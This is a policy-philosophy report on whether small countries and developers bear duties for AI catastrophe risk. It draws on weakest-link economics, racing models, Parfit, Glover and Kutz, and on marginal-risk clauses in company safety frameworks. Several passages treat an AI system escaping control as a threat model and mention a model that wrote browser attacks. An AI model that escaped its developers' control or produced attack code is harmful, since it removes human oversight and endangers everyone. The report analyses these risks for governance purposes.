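The measures so far divide up danger, whereas *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) examines how separate contributions combine into protection. Economists had assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer pointed out that for some goods it is the smallest contribution, as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, and for others it is the largest. If three actors contribute 9, 9 and 1 units of effort, the sum is 19, the minimum is 1 and the maximum is 9. If the weakest actor then raises its effort from 1 to 2, the sum rises only to 20, the minimum doubles and the maximum stays at 9.

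*Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) also sorts global public goods into aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. *Book Review* (Anomaly, 2009) gives examples from that book. Slowing climate change is an aggregate effort, and Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter much. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem that needs every country, since the disease can survive in one and spread again. Deflecting an asteroid is a single best effort, since one country with the right missiles can do it. The minister's argument assumes that AI safety is an aggregate effort, like slowing climate change.

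Misuse of open weights is better described as a weakest-link problem. Criminals can choose whichever capable model has the poorest safeguards, and once its weights are public they can run it anywhere. If nine developers guard a dangerous capability and a tenth releases it, the precautions of the nine achieve little. This applies only to models capable enough to help someone do serious harm, and a tenth careless release adds little risk after nine others. Defences such as software patches and vaccine stockpiles also depend on total effort. Still, a small developer near the frontier can set the level of protection for everyone.

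Among developers near enough to the frontier to build a dangerous system, loss of control in a race comes closest to a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful actor largely determines the total risk. One system that escapes control may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and competition can favour the least careful developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may be the first to build an AI that surpasses humans. When all the developers are about equally careful, though, their risks add up, and each can reduce the total by its own share. One developer dominates the total only when it is much less careful than the others. If nine developers each run a risk of 0.01 per cent a year and a tenth runs 1 per cent, the tenth accounts for over 90 per cent of the total, whatever the developer's size.

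Safety research is mostly a best-effort good. Once one team finds and publishes a reliable way to keep AI systems under control, others can use it, and the second-best method hardly matters. A small country could supply the team that succeeds. More attempts also help. If ten independent teams each had a 10 per cent chance of success, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The best-effort model fits imperfectly because research builds on earlier research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats safety research as adding to a stock of knowledge that lowers all later danger, which is closer to the total-effort case. And if some developers refuse to use a method, the weakest-link case applies again.

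Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than goods that depend on the sum of contributions, and best-effort goods more. In a weakest-link case, an actor that does less than the others lowers its own protection, whereas in a best-effort case it can wait for someone else to succeed. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it. This is only partly encouraging for AI, because a company that publishes a risky model to win customers may care much less than others about the shared protection, and a poor state may be unable to enforce a rule it supports. Barrett's reasoning about weak links suggests that richer states should help such a state for their own sake.

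### What a newcomer does to the others

All these calculations hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, but in a race, one more competitor can change how the others behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

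Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it runs an extra risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at a safety level of s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

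With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams both take full precautions, and the risk is zero. When a third team joins, all three lower their safety to 2/3, and the risk rises to about 33 per cent. The third team wins only a third of the time, so its own AI accounts for about 11 of those 33 percentage points. The other 22 come from the two original teams, which lowered their safety because the third joined. With five teams, the risk is 60 per cent.

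A newcomer can raise the risk even if it has no chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends only on its lead over the second team. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent risk. If a newcomer appears 0.1 behind the leader, the safety level drops to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent. A newcomer further back than the current second team does not change the risk. An actor's effect on the risk here depends on how close it gets to the leader, which its share of compute only partly determines.

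However, adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. When capability matters less, extra teams increase the risk even in this case. Real developers know a good deal about one another through products and benchmarks, so the case where capabilities are public is probably more realistic.

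Gan reaches a similar result with a more detailed model of laboratories dividing compute between research, safety and customers. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. In the model, extra laboratories add no danger if all keep to the same pace, so the whole increase comes from each laboratory putting more of its compute into capability research. That share is 11 per cent with two laboratories, 50 per cent with three and the maximum of 95 per cent with four. Laboratories speed up because each counts only its own fraction of the danger that its speed creates, and each new rival is one more competitor to take the prize from. If every laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, some may slow down as others join, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories. The percentages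 illustrate a scenario built around an assumed 75 per cent risk and are not forecasts. Gan's laboratories are also equal in size, so the model does not show how much danger a far smaller one would add.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and a safety standard that improves at a steady rate. In this model, the laggard also limits how long the leader can pause. The laggard always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance ahead of the standard and then pauses until either the standard or the laggard catches up.

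There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a game where unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps a round and safe development 1 step. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The results did not support the preregistered prediction that a higher maximum risk would make players safer. The strongest predictor of unsafe play was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and the researchers looked for it only after their first predictions had failed. Players risked only their own winnings, so the game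 cannot show how people act when the danger is to everyone.

### Evidence on small developers

No one has measured how the real risk divides between large and small developers. The available evidence from 2026 concerns safeguards and bears mainly on misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares how developers release advanced open-weight models. It finds that their safety practices differ widely and that there is no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release a model. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, wrote the working browser attacks mentioned earlier.

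Specialised tools for biology need much less compute than leading language models, and their safety record is worse. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert report of that name, states that 23 per cent of the best-performing biological AI tools have high misuse potential, and that 61.5 per cent of those are fully open-source. Only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. If the risk of misuse depends mainly on the least protected tool, a laboratory with a tiny share of the world's chips could account for a large share of that risk.

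These figures count missing safeguards, not attacks, and a developer may have tested a capable model without publishing a framework. They are also little help in measuring the risk of loss of control, most of which probably comes from the largest developers, which have the most compute and stronger models than the ones they release. For misuse, though, the weak links get the least oversight. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but apparently does not yet cover open-source ones.

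## Whether a very small contribution can ground a duty

The minister's country hosts some data centres but does not build dangerous models, and the minister argues that closing the data centres would change nothing. Philosophers call this the inefficacy argument. Its first premise, the difference requirement, is that an actor has a duty to refrain from an act because of a harm only if refraining would make a difference to that harm. Its second, the futility claim, is that one small actor's refraining makes no difference. If both are true, a small actor has no such duty. Philosophers have replied mostly in writing about voting, pollution and eating meat, and the duties they support depend on which claim they deny.

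### The argument in Glover and Sinnott-Armstrong

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, separates several excuses that sound alike. Someone who gives nothing to famine relief may say that the gift would be a drop in the ocean. Glover replies that this is often an illusion of scale, because saving one life matters just as much when millions of others are in danger. Another person may say that their act makes no difference at all. This may mean that someone else would do it anyway, which is a separate argument, or that one person cannot change the result.

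Whether one person can change the result depends on how the harm builds up. An election has what Glover calls an absolute threshold. If one candidate gets 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. A voter who knew that the gap would be wide would have no reason to vote, apart from side effects such as party morale. By contrast, using an electric heater during a power shortage might lengthen the power cut for everyone by a hundredth of a second. Nobody would notice, but the effect is real and grows with each further heater. Glover holds that such an act does a fraction of the noticeable harm, so if a hundred heaters together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it.

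Glover argues for this principle with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they come back with moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has taken enough from any villager for the villager to notice. Anyone who counts an unnoticeable harm as zero has to say that the second raid was innocent. Glover makes an exception for small effects that never add up to a noticeable harm, such as those of a single household that ignores an appeal to save electricity.

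Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005) applies the inefficacy argument to climate change, asking whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun. According to lecture notes from the University of Colorado, the obvious principle, that an act is wrong if it causes harm to others, does not condemn the drive. The drive is not necessary for climate change, which would happen anyway, and it is not sufficient, because one drive could not bring it about. Sinnott-Armstrong admits to feeling that the drive is wrong, but surveys other principles and finds none that gives individuals a duty to cut their emissions. *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2018) reaches the same conclusion about "reasonable amounts" of emissions.

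The minister cannot simply borrow this conclusion, because Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is about individuals. He assumes that governments, especially the biggest and richest, can reduce global warming, according to Oxford University Press's *"It's Not My Fault" Self-Quiz*. Even a heavy individual emitter accounts for only about one two-billionth of the world's carbon dioxide, while a country with 1 per cent of the world's AI compute holds a share some 20 million times as large. Sinnott-Armstrong also accepts that it is morally better not to drive wastefully, according to College of Charleston's *It's Not My Fault*, an outline of the essay. So even if the minister won the argument, it would show only that joining the agreement is optional, not that it is pointless.

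### A small chance of making a large difference

The futility claim often rests on treating a small chance of making a difference as no chance. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) lists ignoring small chances among five "mistakes in moral mathematics". Its example is an American voter in a large, closely divided state who has perhaps one chance in 100 million of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of the vote is 200 million times the average benefit per American of electing the better candidate, divided by 100 million, or twice that average. Voting is therefore worthwhile if electing the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting.

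Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) generalises this to harms with a hidden trigger. In a fishing village, each person can take one extra fish without harm until, at some unknown point, the stock becomes too small to recover. Suppose that 1,000 villagers each take an extra fish, which gives them 1 unit of benefit, and the resulting crash does the village 5,000 units of harm. Each villager has one chance in 1,000 of having triggered the crash, so each extra fish has an expected harm of 5 and a benefit of 1. If n people act, with a total harm of B and a total benefit of g, each act has an expected harm of B/n and a benefit of g/n, so whenever the acts together do more harm than good, each act also does more harm than good in expectation.

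Kagan's longer example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. Most customers have no effect on the order, but each has one chance in 25 of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is ordered. Kagan concludes that people who care about consequences should condemn the purchase, but he does not say that they must forbid it, since most such purchases do no harm.

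The calculation assumes that a customer has no idea whether a trigger is near. Suppose instead that the shop orders three crates a day and would change this only if sales fell below 50 or rose above 75. Sales are almost always between 55 and 65, and the butcher throws away whatever is unsold. A customer who knows this has almost no chance of changing the order, so dividing the total harm by the number of customers greatly overstates the effect of one purchase. Cases like this support Mark Budolfson's argument in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility* that nobody has to do something they know to be both burdensome and futile.

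Gunnar Björnsson calls such ranges buffer zones in *On individual and shared obligations*. Björnsson grants that they matter when people know they are in one, as voters do when reliable polls show a clear winner. But a driver cannot know whether they are in a buffer zone for each of the many floods, fires and heat deaths that a little more carbon dioxide might affect, so the average harm per tonne is a reasonable first estimate. The minister would also need evidence of being in a buffer zone. A data centre that only recommends videos is probably in one for catastrophe. But a data centre that rents its chips to a developer training models near the frontier may help that developer cross a danger threshold that nobody can locate in advance.

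### Being one of many who cause a harm

Other philosophers reply that a duty doesn't require making a difference. In one of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Given what the other did, neither killer made a difference, so neither did wrong if wrongdoing requires making one. Parfit finds this absurd and concludes that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To exclude bystanders, he counts only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. On this view, if two developers each publish a model that enables criminals to make the same weapon, neither is excused by the fact that the other's model would have been enough.

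In Parfit's best-known example, the harmless torturers, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause severe pain. Parfit thinks each acts as wrongly as if they had tortured one victim alone. One explanation is that harms can be real without being noticeable. Kagan finds this hard to believe about pain, and Parfit prefers to explain the wrong by what the torturers do together. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's conclusion about imperceptible effects but calls the three main arguments for it "highly questionable".

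Being responsible as a member of a group differs from having a share of the result. Parfit imagines a hundred trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. If a fifth person joins, each can claim a fifth of the rescue, or twenty lives, which is also each one's Shapley value. But the fifth person should go elsewhere if that would save ten other people, since the other four will save the miners anyway. Shares such as those calculated for the three developers may help divide blame or cost, but they do not show where one more rescuer or one more million dollars would do the most good.

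In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for a harm a group causes if they intentionally join the project that causes it, whatever difference their own part makes. Kutz's example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where thousands of airmen took part but hardly any of them individually affected the size of the firestorm. This view fits a cloud company that knowingly supplies a reckless developer, but it fits the minister's country less well, because running data centres for many unrelated customers is not joining a project with them.

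Chad Vance's account in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong* (2025) does not require contributors to share an aim. Björnsson illustrates the point with four people pushing a car over a cliff with a man trapped inside. They need no help, but a passer-by joins in for the exercise. The passer-by does not want the man to die, and he would die anyway, but joining in still seems seriously wrong. Likewise, a company that sees its product contributing to a dangerous race cannot excuse itself by saying that it only wanted the revenue.

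Glover is suspicious of people who care too much about their own part in an evil. In a case he takes from Bernard Williams, soldiers who are about to shoot twenty prisoners offer to free nineteen of them if a traveller shoots the other. A traveller who refuses avoids killing anyone, but nineteen people die who could have been saved. Similarly, a government could refuse on principle to host a careful developer and so leave AI development to a careless one.

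According to Björn Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics Is Not about the Worth of Mere Participation* (2004), Ben Eggleston argues that Parfit's position is inconsistent because Parfit's view of sets commits him to giving weight to mere participation, which conflicts with his reasons for rejecting shares of the total. Petersson defends a reading of Parfit that avoids this conflict.

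Julia Nefsky, as Björnsson describes her view, takes a middle position. A person can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the help is not superfluous. Help is not superfluous when it is possible both that the act will contribute and that the outcome will fail for lack of such acts. Björnsson doubts that this is enough. A weak swimmer could join two people who are struggling to save a drowning man, without improving their chances, or could make things slightly easier for another man who is about to reach the shore safely. Joining the rescue would not be superfluous in Nefsky's sense, but the slight help to the other man seems to matter more. If so, a contribution that leaves the chance of success unchanged has very little weight of its own.

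### A small probability of extinction

Most of these examples concern a harm that is certain to happen, to which each person adds a part too small to notice. With AI, a small actor instead adds a small probability of the whole catastrophe, so it does not matter much whether unnoticeable pains exist. The relevant mistake on Parfit's list is ignoring small chances.

Suppose the total risk that AI kills everyone is about 1 per cent, and one actor contributes a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000. With about 8.2 billion people alive, this amounts to 82,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. A government that learned of a factory likely to kill 82,000 people would not call the effect negligible just because the world has billions of people. Unlike the factory's toll, however, the 82,000 is an average over a one in 100,000 chance that the actor's project kills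 everyone and a much larger chance that it kills nobody.

How far the futility claim reduces this figure depends on how dangerous the other actors are. If the others cause a catastrophe with probability R, and the small actor's project would independently cause one with probability p, the project raises the total risk by p × (1 − R), because the rest of p falls on cases in which the others cause a catastrophe anyway. When R is 1 per cent, the small actor is responsible for 99 per cent of the risk it would create alone, or about 81,000 expected deaths. The number is 41,000 when R is 50 per cent, and still 8,200 when R is 90 per cent. In the earlier example, the small developer's 9 percentage points of risk shrank to 0.36 only because its two rivals were almost certain to build a dangerous system. A minister who thinks that AI is fairly safe therefore cannot also argue that the country's contribution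 is redundant.

The minister has a better case if all the risks come from the same hidden flaw, since a developer that copies the leaders' methods exactly then adds nothing to the total risk. Stopping such a developer would not reduce expected deaths, so the objection has to be that it belongs to a group that together endangers everyone. That is a weaker basis for a demanding duty, given how little Björnsson's swimmer achieves by joining in. But exact copying is rare, because a developer with its own staff, customers and security will usually add some mistakes of its own.

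Another excuse is that nobody could identify a victim of the small actor's decision. Björnsson answers with the example of a town where about 200 people carry a gene that gives them a 50 per cent risk of a fatal lung cancer. Exposing the town to a certain chemical would raise that risk to 52 per cent, causing four more deaths on average. Exposing the town would be wrong even though nobody could say afterwards which of the dead would have lived without the exposure.

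A related excuse is that each person bears only a tiny extra risk. But one in 100,000 is not tiny by the standards of safety regulation. As a yearly risk, it would be ten times the level that UK nuclear regulators treat as broadly acceptable. Even a much smaller risk to each person would count, as Björnsson argues, adapting an argument from Zach Barnett. Imagine ten billion people in a circle, ordered from the best prospects in life to the worst, with neighbours almost equally well off. Everyone then moves one place along, so that the worst-off person jumps to the top and all the others become very slightly worse off. The world contains the same set of lives as before, so it is neither better nor worse. The tiny losses must therefore add up to the one enormous gain.

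### Unreliable estimates and tiny probabilities

Nobody can measure a risk of one in 100,000 for an AI project, and the expected deaths are no more reliable than the probability used to calculate them. But this uncertainty does not make the expected deaths low. If the true risk is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10,000, the average is about one in 20,000 and the expected deaths rise to about 414,000, because the higher risk accounts for almost all of the average. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that the project adds no risk and a 10 per cent chance that it adds one in 100,000, the expected deaths are 8,200.

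The objection is much stronger when nobody knows whether an act raises or lowers the risk. A new data centre might serve a reckless developer or a safety laboratory, and refusing it might send the chips to a country with weaker rules. If the centre is as likely to lower the total risk by one in 100,000 as to raise it by that much, the expected change in deaths is zero. The calculation then gives the minister no reason to refuse the centre, though it does give a reason to find out who would use the chips. The direction of the effect is easier to judge for some other decisions, such as whether to release a model without testing it first.

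Parfit rejects the view that it is irrational to consider very small probabilities at all. He agrees that a person may ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one other person, but a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million people. Engineers also should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, that a given part of a reactor will cause a catastrophe. If there are many reactors with many such parts, there will soon be a catastrophe.

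The same problem would arise if AI actors could ignore any probability below a cut-off of one in 10,000. A thousand companies and data centres might each add a risk of one in 100,000. Each could then ignore its own share, though together they would create a risk of about 1 per cent. A cut-off might be defensible for the total risk, but not for each actor's share, because dividing a risk among enough actors puts every share below the cut-off.

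Parfit says that no chance, however small, should be ignored when the stakes are very high. This is hard to accept without limits, since anyone could then demand any sacrifice by inventing a large enough disaster and giving it a probability of one in a billion billion. A small actor's share of AI risk is different because it is a fraction of a much larger risk, which many of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed put at 10 per cent or more. We can refuse to act on invented probabilities and still count small shares of a risk that we have independent reason to take seriously.

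### Not adding risk and helping to reduce it

The agreement that the minister is reluctant to join includes two kinds of duties. Testing large models before release and turning away some data centres avoid adding risk, while paying for international safety research helps reduce risk that others create. A country could accept the first kind of duty and reject the second.

Kutz's account of complicity, Sinnott-Armstrong's harm principle and Parfit's example of the torturers apply only to actors that add to the risk. They don't establish a duty for a country with no frontier compute, AI companies or chip factories, because it takes no part in the harm. They apply to the minister's country to the extent that its data centres help create the danger.

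Expected value applies equally to both duties, since lowering the risk by one in 100,000 saves as many expected lives as not raising it by that much. If lowering it that much cost a billion dollars, each expected death avoided would cost about $12,000. A country with 1 per cent of the world's people would avoid about 820 expected deaths among its own citizens, at $1.2 million each, so the minister might be able to defend the spending even to voters who cared about nobody abroad. But there is no good evidence that a billion dollars would lower the risk that much. Expected value also applies to other causes, and the same money might do more good if spent on preventing malaria, as Björnsson notes about the climate.

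Parfit's principle about groups covers helping as well as harming. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will share it equally. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, but everyone ought to pour. The duty holds only if people believe that enough others will pour too, and nobody has a reason to add a pint to a full cart. Further safety research can likewise contribute less than its funders expect. In the earlier example of ten teams that each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the tenth raises the overall chance only from 61 to 65 per cent.

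Glover mentions an argument from fairness that applies even when a contribution doesn't improve the outcome. If six people can push a car uphill and eight offer to help, the car will get there without the eighth, but the others will have to push harder. Glover contrasts this with voting, where one person staying home doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Paying for safety research is more like pushing the car. If one of the hundred countries splitting the $100 million safety measure in the earlier example dropped out, the others would each have to pay another $10,000 or so. The minister's country would leave them with a larger bill even if the research succeeded either way.

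Björnsson explains how several parties can share such a duty. On this account, a group has a shared obligation to do something if it is morally important and the group would do it if all its members cared as much as morality can demand. The group needs no leader or common decision. Björnsson imagines some teenagers who have chased a cat up a tree and need two people to put up a ladder. If all the others refuse to help, a willing teenager has no individual duty to get the cat down, because nobody could do it alone. But the willing teenager still shares with the others an obligation to rescue it, which the group is failing to meet.

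States could share an obligation to limit AI risk in the same way, even though no small state can limit it alone. Each state's duty follows from what a state that cared enough would do, and Björnsson thinks such a state would try to improve the chances of success where it could. A state's help can also make a solution faster, cheaper or fairer, even if it doesn't make one more likely. The account does not settle how much each state should contribute, but Björnsson suggests that this may depend on its capacity, its past responsibility and how much it has gained.

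Elizabeth Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, separates the two duties most clearly, though for individuals rather than states. Kahn argues that when many uncoordinated acts threaten serious harm, people's main duty is a "collectivization duty" to work with others towards institutions that can prevent the harm reliably and fairly. A duty of restraint applies in the meantime, when the harm is close, institutions will come too late and holding back could still help. Kahn bases restraint on Nefsky's view instead of Parfit's because many people will not comply, and a principle has to protect potential victims even then.

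For the minister's country, joining the agreement would be a way of carrying out the collectivization duty, while switching off its chips alone would be restraint. A government that refuses to switch off its chips alone because it would achieve so little has not yet given a reason to refuse to join the agreement. Whether the collectivization duty applies to states that add no risk depends on its basis. Kahn imposes it on those who contribute to the harm, which would leave out a country without AI compute. Stephanie Collins, whose work Kahn draws on, bases it on being able to help when no existing body can do the job, which could include nearly every state.

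## The argument that others would impose the risk anyway

The minister has another argument, which does not depend on the country's size. If the country turns away a data centre, the investor will build it across the border, where the same chips will do the same work. This is the replaceability argument, that an actor may impose a risk because others would impose it anyway.

Glover treats the argument that others would impose the risk anyway as a different excuse from the claim that one's own part is too small to matter. A company that trained half the world's frontier models would have a large part in the danger, but could still argue that its staff, chips and customers would go to rivals if it closed. A tiny laboratory that published the only AI tool able to design a certain toxin could not make this argument, however few chips it owned.

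How far the argument excuses an actor depends on what would happen if the actor held back. Let p be the risk the actor creates by going ahead, r the chance that someone else steps in if it doesn't, and q the risk that this replacement would create. If these risks are small, going ahead adds roughly p − r × q. Suppose p is 0.1 per cent. If an equally risky replacement is certain, going ahead adds nothing. If there is only an even chance of one, going ahead adds 0.05 percentage points. If a replacement three times as risky is certain, going ahead lowers the total risk by 0.2 percentage points, so the actor has a reason to continue as well as an excuse.

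In estimating how much risk it adds, an actor can subtract only the risks that others would create because it held back. A rival that is already building a dangerous system will create its own risk in either case, so that risk does not offset the actor's. Even when someone else would impose the same risk, they would often do so later. If a published model adds a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and someone else would publish an equally risky one in six months, publishing it now still adds about 0.05 per cent.

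### What company policies allow

AI companies have written versions of the argument into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen organisations with such a framework in October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred openly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

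OpenAI's April 2025 framework added a section on marginal risk. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for the same capabilities. It must first confirm rigorously that the other developer has done this, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to validate that claim.

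The other companies' wording is vaguer. Google DeepMind says it may adjust its security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon consider how much a model adds to the tools people already have, and Microsoft includes open-weight models among those tools. Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model".

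Under a literal reading of Meta's definition, two companies could each use the other's release as an excuse. If they released equally capable models in the same week, and either model would enable a terrorist to carry out an attack, neither model would count as critical, because the terrorist could carry out the attack with the other. Parfit's two killers, who each fired a fatal shot, could defend themselves in the same way. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

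Few other industries reason like this. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, but Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor has had more deaths. The nearest parallel they find is research on viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add fairly little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

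### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, allowed it to loosen its own restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, though it did not lower the safeguards it already had. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

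Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its own development work and reports on the results. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that not even a top-tier state could steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone.

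An appendix lists what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost or that roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, while it has a significant lead |
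| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promises to delay do not cover every case. Suppose that Anthropic and three competitors all have highly capable models, and that two of the competitors can show their models are safe but the third cannot. Anthropic is not ahead, and not all its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. One careless competitor, even a small one, is enough to release Anthropic from both. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic. In *Anthropic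 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that the company commits to safety only when it is in the lead.

These conditions may already matter. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, judging by the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the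 company is considering another update to its policy.

Anthropic has also set rules for its own use of the argument. If it believes AI developers together impose a high risk, and it justifies going ahead partly by the risk others impose, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. These rules make the argument easier for outsiders to criticise, but they do not limit how much risk the argument can justify.

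### Why a lone pause might make things worse

Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. In terms of the calculation above, they think r is high and q is larger than p.

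The racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman partly supports this. In the earlier example with public capabilities, the risk of disaster was 40 per cent when the leader was 0.6 ahead of the second team. Suppose a third team is 0.1 behind the second. If the leader drops out, the second team leads by only 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If the second team drops out instead, the leader is 0.7 ahead, and the risk falls to 30 per cent. So the argument can work for a careful leader but fail for the second team.

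But a developer can pause without dropping out. One with a six-month lead could use some of that time for safety and still keep the lead, which is roughly what Anthropic promises to do when it is clearly ahead. Companies can also slow down by small amounts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It is too early to tell whether competitors used the time to catch up, but the fixes show that a unilateral delay can be useful.

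In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whether or not other companies did the same. Amodei wrote that common limits on the rate of AI progress, by contrast, would need coordination across the industry and then between governments. Verification matters because it can change the kind of problem companies face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do. But if a company thinks its own system has a large chance of killing everyone, including its own staff, it may prefer to hold back as long as the others do. Krueger, the critic of marginal risk, compares that situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch the stag only if all of them cooperate, and each wants to cooperate if the others will. Trustworthy evidence that competitors were holding back might then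 be enough to stop the race.

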